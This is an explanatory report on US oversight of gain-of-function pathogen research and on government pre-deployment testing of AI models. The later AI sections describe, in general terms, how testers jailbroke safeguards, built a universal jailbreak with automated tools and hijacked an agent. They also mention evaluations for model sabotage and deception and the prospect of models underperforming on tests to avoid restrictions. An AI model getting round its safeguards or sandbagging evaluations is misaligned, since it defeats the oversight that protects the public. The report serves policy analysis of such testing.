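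Officials told GAO they kept the panel's work private because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, proposals contain intellectual property, and reviewers criticize more freely in private. GAO accepted that some details were sensitive. But it noted that NIH publishes the selection criteria for its ordinary grant reviewers, and thought the department could at least say what expertise its panel had and how the panel applied its criteria. This seems right to me, because describing the panel's expertise would expose nobody and would answer part of the objection.

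Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the panel was consistent. According to the official list, the panel found the enhanced-pathogen part of the 2019 project unacceptable as proposed, but GAO reported that the panel had found the project acceptable with additional safeguards. In both accounts, NIH funded only a version without that work. The panel may have worded its advice so that it supports either description, but without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it refused the project or approved it with conditions.

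All four referrals came from NIAID. CDC told GAO that it rarely funds such research and had received no requests by September 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration had funded none. The low number of referrals could reflect either a narrow definition or a lax reading of it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the projects that NIAID did not refer.

### The EcoHealth grant

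In May 2014, NIAID gave EcoHealth a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would start to infect people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the experiments built chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from two others.

The pause began five months later. In May 2016, after a progress report described chimeras that resembled SARS, NIAID wrote to EcoHealth that the work might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied in June that the work was very unlikely to make anything more harmful, and offered to stop and tell NIAID if an altered virus grew much better than expected. In July NIAID concluded that the pause did not cover the work, because it did not expect the chimeras to cause more disease or spread more easily in mammals. But it turned EcoHealth's offer into a condition, requiring EcoHealth to stop work on any chimera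 that grew more than ten times better than the virus it came from and to report the data.

The condition was a sensible compromise because it let the research continue while giving NIAID a way to act on new evidence. Officials later told GAO that they used growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how virulent or transmissible these new viruses were. Faster growth does not prove that a virus is more dangerous to people, but it is a good reason to reassess it.

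NIAID then failed to keep the condition stable, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025).

| Award | What it said about virus growth |
|---|---|
| Third year (2016) | Stop and report if a chimera grows more than ten times better than its parent strain |
| Fourth year (2017) | Nothing; NIAID left the condition out by mistake |
| Fifth year (2018) | Report immediately if a virus grows more than ten times better than wild strains; further work may need P3CO review |
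| Renewal (2019) | Nothing; NIAID judged that the framework did not apply to the new work |

The 2018 version no longer required EcoHealth to stop, and it used wild strains instead of the parent strain as the baseline for the altered viruses. In July 2018 NIAID reviewed the grant under the new framework and again decided not to refer it.

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. In *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), the HHS Office of Inspector General blamed EcoHealth for filing late and NIH for not requesting the report until July 2021, though NIH's rules required it to follow up on a missing report within 30 days. When NIH staff read the report, they concluded that a chimera had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately.

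EcoHealth disputed this, arguing that the experiment was the same one it had described in its April 2018 report, so NIH already knew about it. NIH staff compared the two descriptions and thought they more likely described different experiments. The staff asked for the original laboratory notebooks, which EcoHealth did not have and the Wuhan institute never supplied. EcoHealth also said that the reporting system had locked it out in 2019, but NIH's records showed no lockout.

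EcoHealth's version, if true, would be worse for NIH, because NIAID would have had the result two months before it rewrote the growth limit and three months before it decided the grant needed no departmental review. Democratic staff on the House committee that investigated the grant thought the 2018 report, too, arguably showed growth above the limit. The inspector general agreed with NIH that an entry in an annual report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had ever explained how and when EcoHealth should notify it.

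### Termination, reinstatement and debarment

NIH first stopped the grant for a different reason. On April 19, 2020, it told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute while it reviewed allegations that the institute had released the virus that causes COVID-19. Five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience". The inspector general found that federal rules do not allow termination on that ground, and that NIH had not told EcoHealth how to appeal or given it a chance to respond.

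EcoHealth appealed anyway. On July 8 NIH withdrew the termination, reinstated the grant and suspended it in the same letter, this time citing reports of serious biosafety problems in Wuhan. In June NIH had awarded EcoHealth a new grant to study the risk of animal viruses infecting people in Southeast Asia, and in September it added another, on Nipah virus in Bangladesh. If NIH's concern was with the Wuhan institute alone, it needed to end only that institute's share of the suspended grant, as it eventually did in August 2022.

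NIAID also screened the three grants differently. The 2014 grant was on the agenda of its weekly gain-of-function meeting in June 2016. For the Southeast Asia grant, staff noticed a possible enhanced pathogen and asked EcoHealth for details. They decided within about a week that the framework did not apply, without sending the question to NIAID's internal review committee, but required EcoHealth to stop work if certain results appeared. For the Nipah grant, NIAID told the auditors that the application had contained enough information to decide whether the framework applied, and supplied no further record that it had considered a referral.

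Different projects can deserve different treatment, and the auditors did not judge the science behind any of these decisions. But NIAID's procedure told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a project to the committee. The inspector general asked NIH to check whether staff were following it.

The department suspended EcoHealth from all federal funding on May 15, 2024. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) cited the late report, the failure to notify NIAID about virus growth and the missing notebooks. KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group* reported that EcoHealth strongly disagreed and would contest the decision. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth for five years. By then EcoHealth had dismissed its president, Peter Daszak, and promised to do no more research on genetically altered viruses, but the deciding official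 thought these changes came too late to be believable.

None of these actions reversed NIAID's 2016 and 2018 decisions. The department punished EcoHealth for breaking the grant's conditions, and its 2025 memorandum repeated NIAID's finding that neither the pause nor the framework covered the work, without criticizing it.

### Two readings of one definition

Critics say NIAID got the classification wrong. The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority linked EcoHealth to gain-of-function research in *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak*, and called a laboratory incident involving such research the most likely origin of COVID-19. That origin claim remains disputed, and NIH told the inspector general that it did not believe either of the contested experiments was associated with the virus.

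The argument about how to classify the Wuhan experiments is separate from the argument about the pandemic. In the everyday sense, a virus that grows better after scientists alter it has gained a function. The pause used a narrower test based on the expected effect in mammals, and the 2017 framework was narrower still, requiring the result to be a probable pandemic threat to people. Someone can therefore call the Wuhan experiments gain-of-function research in the everyday sense, and NIH can still be right that they didn't need a special review.

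NIH officials gave GAO two reasons why the framework did not apply. One was that nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect humans, so the viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens. This reason is weak because the framework's definition applies to the virus an experiment produces, whatever pathogen it starts with. Natural H5N1 does not spread easily between people, yet NIAID referred projects for review that might make bird flu spread among mammals.

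Their other reason was that they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans. This does address the framework's criterion, and a surprising result in 2018 or 2019 would not prove that the expectation was unreasonable when NIAID formed it. The disputed result also came from mice, so it is weak evidence about spread between people. But NIAID had set a growth limit because it lacked data on these viruses, so it cannot have been very sure of its prediction. Given that doubt, a referral would have been more cautious, and it would have been little burden because the panel had a light workload.

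### What the 2023 reviews found

GAO's main concern was that the framework never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean that an experiment is more likely than not to produce an enhanced pathogen, while others would take it to mean that the experiment is certain to produce one. Under either reading, an agency could withhold from review an experiment with a one-in-five chance of creating a pandemic virus. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the wording was subjective. NIH officials called it well defined and adequate, although NIAID had written its own guidance on how to apply it.

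GAO recommended a written standard for the phrase and more openness about the panel. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and both recommendations were still open in March 2025. GAO also noted that the framework applied only to projects seeking the department's money. In April 2021, CDC learned of planned work that might enhance the virus that causes COVID-19 only because the institution volunteered the information. CDC responded by regulating combinations of that virus with the original SARS virus.

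NSABB (2023) worried that the definition's emphasis on viruses that are both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could make reviewers overlook dangerous research. It wanted the rules to include moderately transmissible or virulent pathogens, and to make clear that the starting organism need not already be a pandemic threat. The second change would have removed NIH's first reason for not referring the EcoHealth grant. Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* gave COVID-19 as an example of what the wider definition would add. GAO, however, had used the virus that causes it as an example of a pathogen the existing definition covered. If official reviewers and reporters could not agree on whether the rule covered such a well-known virus, program staff would have struggled to apply it consistently to obscure ones.

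Virologists replied that broader rules would cover routine work. Researchers often adapt viruses to grow in cells or laboratory animals, and many ordinary experiments could make a moderately harmful virus slightly worse without creating any risk of a pandemic. If each experiment needed a departmental review, the delays could discourage work on vaccines and treatments. The 2014 pause supports this worry, because NIAID's first letters stopped flu surveillance that the institute later said it never meant to stop. But only four projects had gone to the panel under the framework in seven years, so the government could have widened the framework considerably before routine research made up most of the panel's work.

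## Why was pathogen research stopped again in 2025?

In 2025, a new president ordered agencies to stop dangerous pathogen research until the White House had written better rules, because he thought the previous administration had supervised it too loosely. No laboratory accident prompted the order. The White House had just rewritten the rules after years of complaints about the P3CO framework, and the new version was due to take effect the day after the order.

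### The policy that never started

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* came out on May 6, 2024, with a start date of May 6, 2025. It created a single review process for two kinds of research that separate policies had covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

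Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, whose results someone could misuse with little or no modification. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*, a project potentially fell into this category if it used a listed agent or toxin and researchers could reasonably expect a listed result. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which the P3CO framework had called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* warned staff that this work also carried biosafety risks.

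The policy shifted some of the screening from funders to laboratories. Researchers had to flag such work in their proposals, and the funding agency then decided whether it qualified. Institutions had to review flagged projects and plan how to limit the risks, and Category 2 proposals also needed department-level review before an agency could fund them. Some routine work stayed outside Category 2. An appendix from Texas Tech University lists among its examples testing antivirals against circulating human viruses, as long as nobody expects the tests to produce a resistant pandemic strain. In 2014, drug developers had feared that the pause would stop this kind of test.

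### Executive Order 14292

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight, and of approving NIH funding for research in China and other countries with weak supervision. He also cited COVID-19 as evidence of the risk. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* treated the order as an attempt to base policy on an unproven account of the pandemic's origin.

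The complaint about oversight was better supported than the one about COVID-19, because auditors had documented how poorly NIH monitored the EcoHealth grant. But the auditors had examined the old system, and the administration stopped the 2024 policy a day before it took effect, so it could not find out whether that policy worked better.

The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. For other such research, including domestic projects, the White House science office was to write guidance on suspending work at least until a replacement for the 2024 policy was ready. The replacement was due within 120 days, by September 2, 2025.

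The order's definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease. A project had to seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes:

1. The agent becomes more harmful.
2. It disrupts a useful immune response or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It resists useful drugs or other treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
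5. It infects different hosts or tissues.
6. People become more susceptible to it.
7. Researchers create or rebuild an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research also had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences", a phrase the order did not define. Many ordinary experiments produce one of the seven outcomes. For example, microbiologists grow bacteria that resist a drug to learn how the drug works. How much research the halt would cover therefore depended on how officials interpreted "significant societal consequences".

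### What NIH stopped

NIH acted on the order on June 18 with the notice *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025). NIH would terminate support for projects that met the definition in the foreign countries concerned and suspend support for those that met it elsewhere. Grantees had until June 30 to review their own work and report anything NIH had missed. NIH had already stopped accepting new applications for such research with due dates after May 7.

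The order allowed exceptions if agencies reported them to the White House science office for review, but NIH announced that it would not accept exception requests.

Treatment Action Group (2025), a New York organisation that campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards by late July. It counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. NIH had listed 12 of those under the third outcome, resistance to treatment. Most of the 22 used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

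Tuberculosis is a poor fit for a policy justified by the danger of a new pandemic. It spreads slowly, doctors can treat it, and drug-resistant strains already circulate. An experiment that makes it resistant to a drug does carry some risk, since an infected laboratory worker would be harder to treat. But researchers hope to defeat resistant strains by studying them, and tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent, about 1.3 million a year by the group's figures.

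NIH's own reviewers seem to have thought so too. Treatment Action Group cited a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had overruled agency experts and added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. NIH disputed the interpretation but not the basic facts. In a statement on X, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the director's office had asked NIAID for every project that could *potentially* fall under the definition, but staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with a final determination to come under the new policy.

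The two sides disagreed about who should apply the definition, and when. NIAID's staff had asked whether each project could cause serious harm as well as whether it produced a listed outcome, as the definition seems to require. NIH's leadership wanted to pause everything first and review the projects later. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it went further than NIH's own notice, which had announced suspensions only for projects "meeting the definition". It also made the length of each suspension depend on a policy that nobody had yet written.

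In a letter to the White House that the journal *Science* obtained, Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. NIH seems to have left most of those alone. In September 2026, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 republished from the WeChat account 科技导报, put the number of projects still paused at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the stopped work involved antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. If the first count was only slightly above 40, NIH must have reinstated very few projects in more than a year.

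Forty organisations protested in a letter to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, which the American Society for Microbiology published on July 29 (ASM, 2025). They accepted the need to manage biosafety risks but argued that existing reviews already covered the suspended work. They wrote that NIH's stop-work orders applied to experiments that tuberculosis laboratories had performed safely for more than 40 years. Some signatories had an obvious interest in research funding, but NIH's own reviewers reportedly raised similar objections.

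Biosecurity specialists had more mixed reactions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wrote in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order included promising steps but also put at risk research that protects Americans from biological threats.

### How the halt differed from the one in 2014

| | 2014 pause | 2025 halt |
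|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accidents at federal laboratories, after a long dispute about bird flu experiments | A new administration's view of COVID-19 and of earlier oversight |
| Agents | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease |
| Expected result | More transmissible or more harmful in mammals by the respiratory route | Any of seven outcomes, if the societal consequences could be significant |
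| Exceptions | NIH exempted 10 of 21 projects | NIH accepted no requests |
| Deliberation | Public NSABB meetings and a commissioned risk-benefit study | Consultation among agencies and White House officials |
| Planned length | About a year | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days |

The lack of exceptions probably did the most damage. In 2014 NIH also stopped too much research at first, but it could correct its mistakes and exempt urgent work. In 2025 a tuberculosis researcher who thought NIH had misread a project could not ask for an exemption.

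The order also did not provide for public consultation before the new rules came out. NIH has shown that it can consult the public, as it did on a separate laboratory biosafety policy. It held six regional listening sessions before proposing that policy in August 2026, then gave the public two months to comment on the draft (NIH, 2026). However, the White House replaced the 2024 policy in under 15 months, less than half the time the government took after 2014, though it still missed its own deadline by more than ten months.

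### The replacement policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and agencies announced it on July 28. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and presented it as fulfilling a promise of strong and transparent oversight.

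Under earlier rules, reviewers could approve even very risky experiments if the benefits were large enough. The new policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are nearly the same as in the order, but the policy adds harm to animals and plants and names mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). The ban on rebuilding extinct agents would rule out work such as the 2012 reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus by a team led by an NIH scientist, which 虎嗅网 recounted.

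A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can receive money after a single government-wide panel has reviewed it. This arrangement repairs several faults of the P3CO process:

- The panel must name its members and report every year on its recommendations.
- It may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the policy did not apply to their work. The P3CO panel saw only what agencies chose to send.
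- A researcher whose work may have crossed into the banned class must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. This duty covers all federally funded work, whereas NIH wrote a similar one into EcoHealth's grant alone and left it out by mistake a year later.

The policy's weak point is the boundary between banned and reviewable research. It bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and makes research that "could potentially" lead to one reviewable, but defines neither phrase. It defines "has the potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial, but that phrase does not appear in the definition of either class. The policy also requires a risk mitigation plan for reviewable projects, but specifies that this is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, that would forbid the work the panel exists to approve.

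Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of the riskiest experiments, said the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The penalties make some chilling effect likely, whatever the intention. A researcher who fails to recognize and report banned work may lose federal life science funding for up to five years, and so may the institution. Universities therefore have good reason to discourage borderline experiments that the panel might have approved.

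The policy does give tuberculosis researchers some reason for hope. It finally explains what counts as a significant consequence, with examples such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A laboratory strain of a slow-spreading, treatable disease would rarely have consequences that severe. Medical countermeasures also remain legal, and reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to them against its risks.

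CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a more practical objection from Allen Segal, the chief strategy officer of ASM. Segal welcomed the policy as a step toward holding other countries to American standards, but argued that at home the government should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk banning useful research. The ban also covers only federally funded work, which leaves a large gap. Trump's order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with any legislation it required, but the July 2026 policy still left this for an interagency working group to explore.

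### What researchers may do in late 2026

The suspension continued after the new policy came out. In its July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH kept all flagged projects paused pending its own requirements. The government will lift the suspension once agencies issue their guidance and set up the review panel. Counting from July 20, the panel was due by October 18 and the guidance by November 17. As of early December 2026, NIH does not appear to have published its guidance.

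In the meantime, laboratories can continue federally funded work that nobody has flagged, but they have to keep checking it against the definitions and stop if it starts to meet them. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as designing a virus on a computer, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Making that virus in a laboratory would bring the project under the rules. Researchers with flagged projects have to wait, possibly for longer than the suspension lasts. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own review committees, and a reviewable proposal cannot go forward until its university has procedures in place. The panel then aims to finish each review within 90 days. If a university and the panel both used all their time, a tuberculosis project that NIH suspended in July 2025 would restart in April 2027 at the earliest.

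## What do the AI testing agreements commit governments and companies to?

Under agreements reached between August 2024 and May 2026, AI developers give US government testers access to new models before public release. The published terms do not let the testers block a release, and they do not protect a developer if officials later decide to stop its model. The government had to ask for this access because AI developers do not depend on federal grants, unlike pathogen researchers, who can lose their grants for breaking federal rules.

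### Five companies and two governments

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to sign memoranda of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The memoranda set terms for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the chance to have the institute test the company's models "before widespread deployment", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). But the memoranda are not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so a company could skip a test without breaching a contract.

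In May 2026 NIST announced that the two agreements had new terms, which reflected directives from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not explain what had changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two gaps in the earlier versions, which did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer.

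The second gap narrowed on May 5, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. US officials had grown alarmed at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had announced a preview of the model in April and given it only to selected organisations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* pointed out that the government kept the terms of the new agreements private, along with any controls it might impose after a bad result. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department took its announcement offline within a week without giving a reason.

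Microsoft published the fullest description of its side in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company promised to work with NIST on methods, datasets and workflows for testing how AI systems fail or can be misused. It also mentioned joint testing of its own models, but did not publicly promise to submit every model or to wait for the results.

Microsoft also signed with UK AISI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the British institute already had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This access is also voluntary and can lapse. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from British pre-release testing in September 2026.

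CAISI and UK AISI often work together. CAISI has about $15 million this year, and UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### One evaluation, step by step

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the government testers, and together their accounts cover most of what happens in an evaluation.

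*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave government testers. The company supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers develop their attacks on an unprotected version and then refine them against increasingly strong defenses. Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the scores that its classifiers (the filters that watch for jailbreaks) assigned to each attempt. With the scores, testers can tell whether a failed attack came close to succeeding.

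OpenAI went further in some respects. According to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so a jailbreak that government testers find may be much harder for anyone else to find. OpenAI has an interest in making this point, but it is right. For the same reason, if government testers fail to find a jailbreak, that is better evidence of safety than if outsiders fail.

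CAISI focuses on the risks of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how one leading developer divided the work. CAISI and UK AISI tested for these risks and attacked the safeguards, while the private groups METR and Apollo Research looked for sabotage and deception by the model itself. UK AISI started with a broader list of risks that included societal impacts and autonomous systems (techUK, 2024).

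Outside evaluators have little time to test a model before release. At the same developer, the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. Some collaborations last longer because they are not tied to a launch. UK AISI probed OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August, and the two teams met about once a week.

The extra time can change the result. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had seen the product early, but it attacked the version already on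 sale.

The results go to the developer and to other government agencies. CAISI shares them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists from agencies including the Defense Department, the NSA and NIH. The public gets much less. UK AISI, for example, releases only some of its findings and keeps its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests. In 2024 the two institutes did publish results for OpenAI's o1 and, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, for an Anthropic model. Developers also publish some findings in their own safety reports. According to Transformer, Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or Anthropic may have left out what CAISI found.

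When a government test finds a problem, the developer decides how to respond. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the company responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Neither company described a case in which a government test delayed a launch, possibly because every problem had a quick fix. There is no public case in which officials considered a flaw serious and the company considered it minor.

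### What no one has agreed

Judging by what the parties have published, the AI agreements leave open four questions that reviewers of pathogen research answered under the P3CO framework.

| | Pathogen research under P3CO | AI testing agreements |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as passing? | Eight criteria, all of which a project must meet | No published standard |
| Who can refuse? | The funding agency, on the panel's advice | Nobody but the developer |
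| How long does the result hold? | For the project as funded | Not stated |
| What if a danger appears later? | The agency can write a duty to stop and report into the grant | Not stated |

The lack of a pass mark is deliberate. The British testers do not certify models, and the purposes they have given for their tests do not require it. The AI Safety Institute described its tests as evidence for governments to use in deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Its successor, the AI Security Institute, also wants the tests to help companies strengthen their security.

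The lack of an expiry date is a bigger problem, because a test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Government testers working with Anthropic built an automated system that improves jailbreaks and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Safeguards that withstood every attack one month may therefore fail the next because the attacks have improved.

The 2024 memoranda provided for access after release, so the parties must have expected to find problems then. Yet they have published nothing about how quickly a developer must repair a flaw, or how serious a flaw must be before the model should be withdrawn. For a time, the EcoHealth grant had a stopping rule, the tenfold limit on virus growth. An equivalent rule for AI might apply when a universal jailbreak still works a set number of days after someone reports it.

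Informal arrangements may make companies more willing to disclose weaknesses. Anthropic handed over a list of its own, but a company might share much less with an office that could use the list to block its product, so giving CAISI a veto could make its tests worse. Other officials can still act, though, whether or not they took part in the testing. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and CAISI's tests of Anthropic's new model seem to have had little influence on the suspension of Fable 5.

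### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 could have filled some of these gaps. Trump postponed an earlier version in May amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That draft proposed a voluntary 90-day review, which the final order cut to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

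The White House counted the 30-day period back from the model's release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Several summaries instead count back from its public release. The government can help choose the partners. The order sets no minimum time between release to partners and release to the public, so the public could get a model the day after the partners do.

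The order also covers only hacking. The agencies had until August to develop the classified tests that help decide whether a model is covered, and those tests measure only cyber capabilities. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers too, but the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

The order gives security agencies the leading role, assigning the framework to the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It requires consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST's director but does not name CAISI. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials had pushed to put AI security under the traditional national security agencies. Their case was reasonable, because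 the NSA knows far more than a small standards office about how foreign states attack computer networks, and it can compare a model's abilities with classified examples. But CAISI had far more practice at testing unreleased models, and its agreements already allowed classified testing.

The administration insisted that it was not creating a licensing system. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach" and promises that the administration will be a partner to innovators. But the order does not assure developers that the government won't stop their models. Its clause on licensing and preclearance applies only to the section on frontier models. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws and adds that the order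 gives nobody a right to enforce against the government. So a developer could hand over its model for the full 30 days, hear no objection, launch, and have no claim under the order if an agency then used one of those powers.

The Congressional Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

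### Why officials stopped CAISI publishing

On June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's article on the Journal's report. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

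The reported reason was concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed public evaluation could show attackers which model is best at a particular kind of attack, or which safeguards fail. Developers may also share less if they expect a government report to disclose their models' weaknesses. If the government publishes its test questions, companies can train models to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would bring restrictions.

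In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

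Budd's example is strong because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a secret warning would reach few of the people who need it. Publishing results also lets outsiders check whether the government is consistent, which the P3CO panel's secrecy made very hard. If CAISI keeps its results secret, nobody outside government can tell whether officials who stop a model have learned something new or changed their minds about what they already knew.

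Withholding some details could address most of the security worry. The 2024 report on o1 gave the share of hacking puzzles the model had solved, which is of little use to an attacker, and UK AISI routinely publishes only part of its findings. A complete halt was therefore hard to justify for long, and it either had exceptions or ended fairly soon. NIST has since listed CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released in June and August, after the instruction.

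## Why was Claude Fable 5 suspended three days after release?

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 after Amazon reported a way around its safeguards and Anthropic declined to take the model down. The government and Anthropic roughly agree on that, but they disagree about how serious the flaw was, whether Anthropic refused to fix it, and whether the government had approved the launch. Most accounts of the private calls come from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic, and each group had reason to blame the other.

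### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on both versions, explains that they differ in their filters. In Fable 5, a small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. The filters screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through distillation, and work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the app tells the user. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

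Mythos 5 has no such filters for hacking. Anthropic supplied it to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

The filters matter because the underlying model is far better at hacking than Opus 4.8. When Anthropic asked each model to build a working attack from a set of known Firefox crashes, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9 percent. UK AISI found that an early version of Mythos 5 could complete a full takeover of a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, although the network had weak security and nobody defending it. A Fable 5 user who wants to hack therefore gets roughly the help Opus 4.8 would give while the filters work, and help close to Mythos 5's level if they fail completely.

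### What testers had found by June 9

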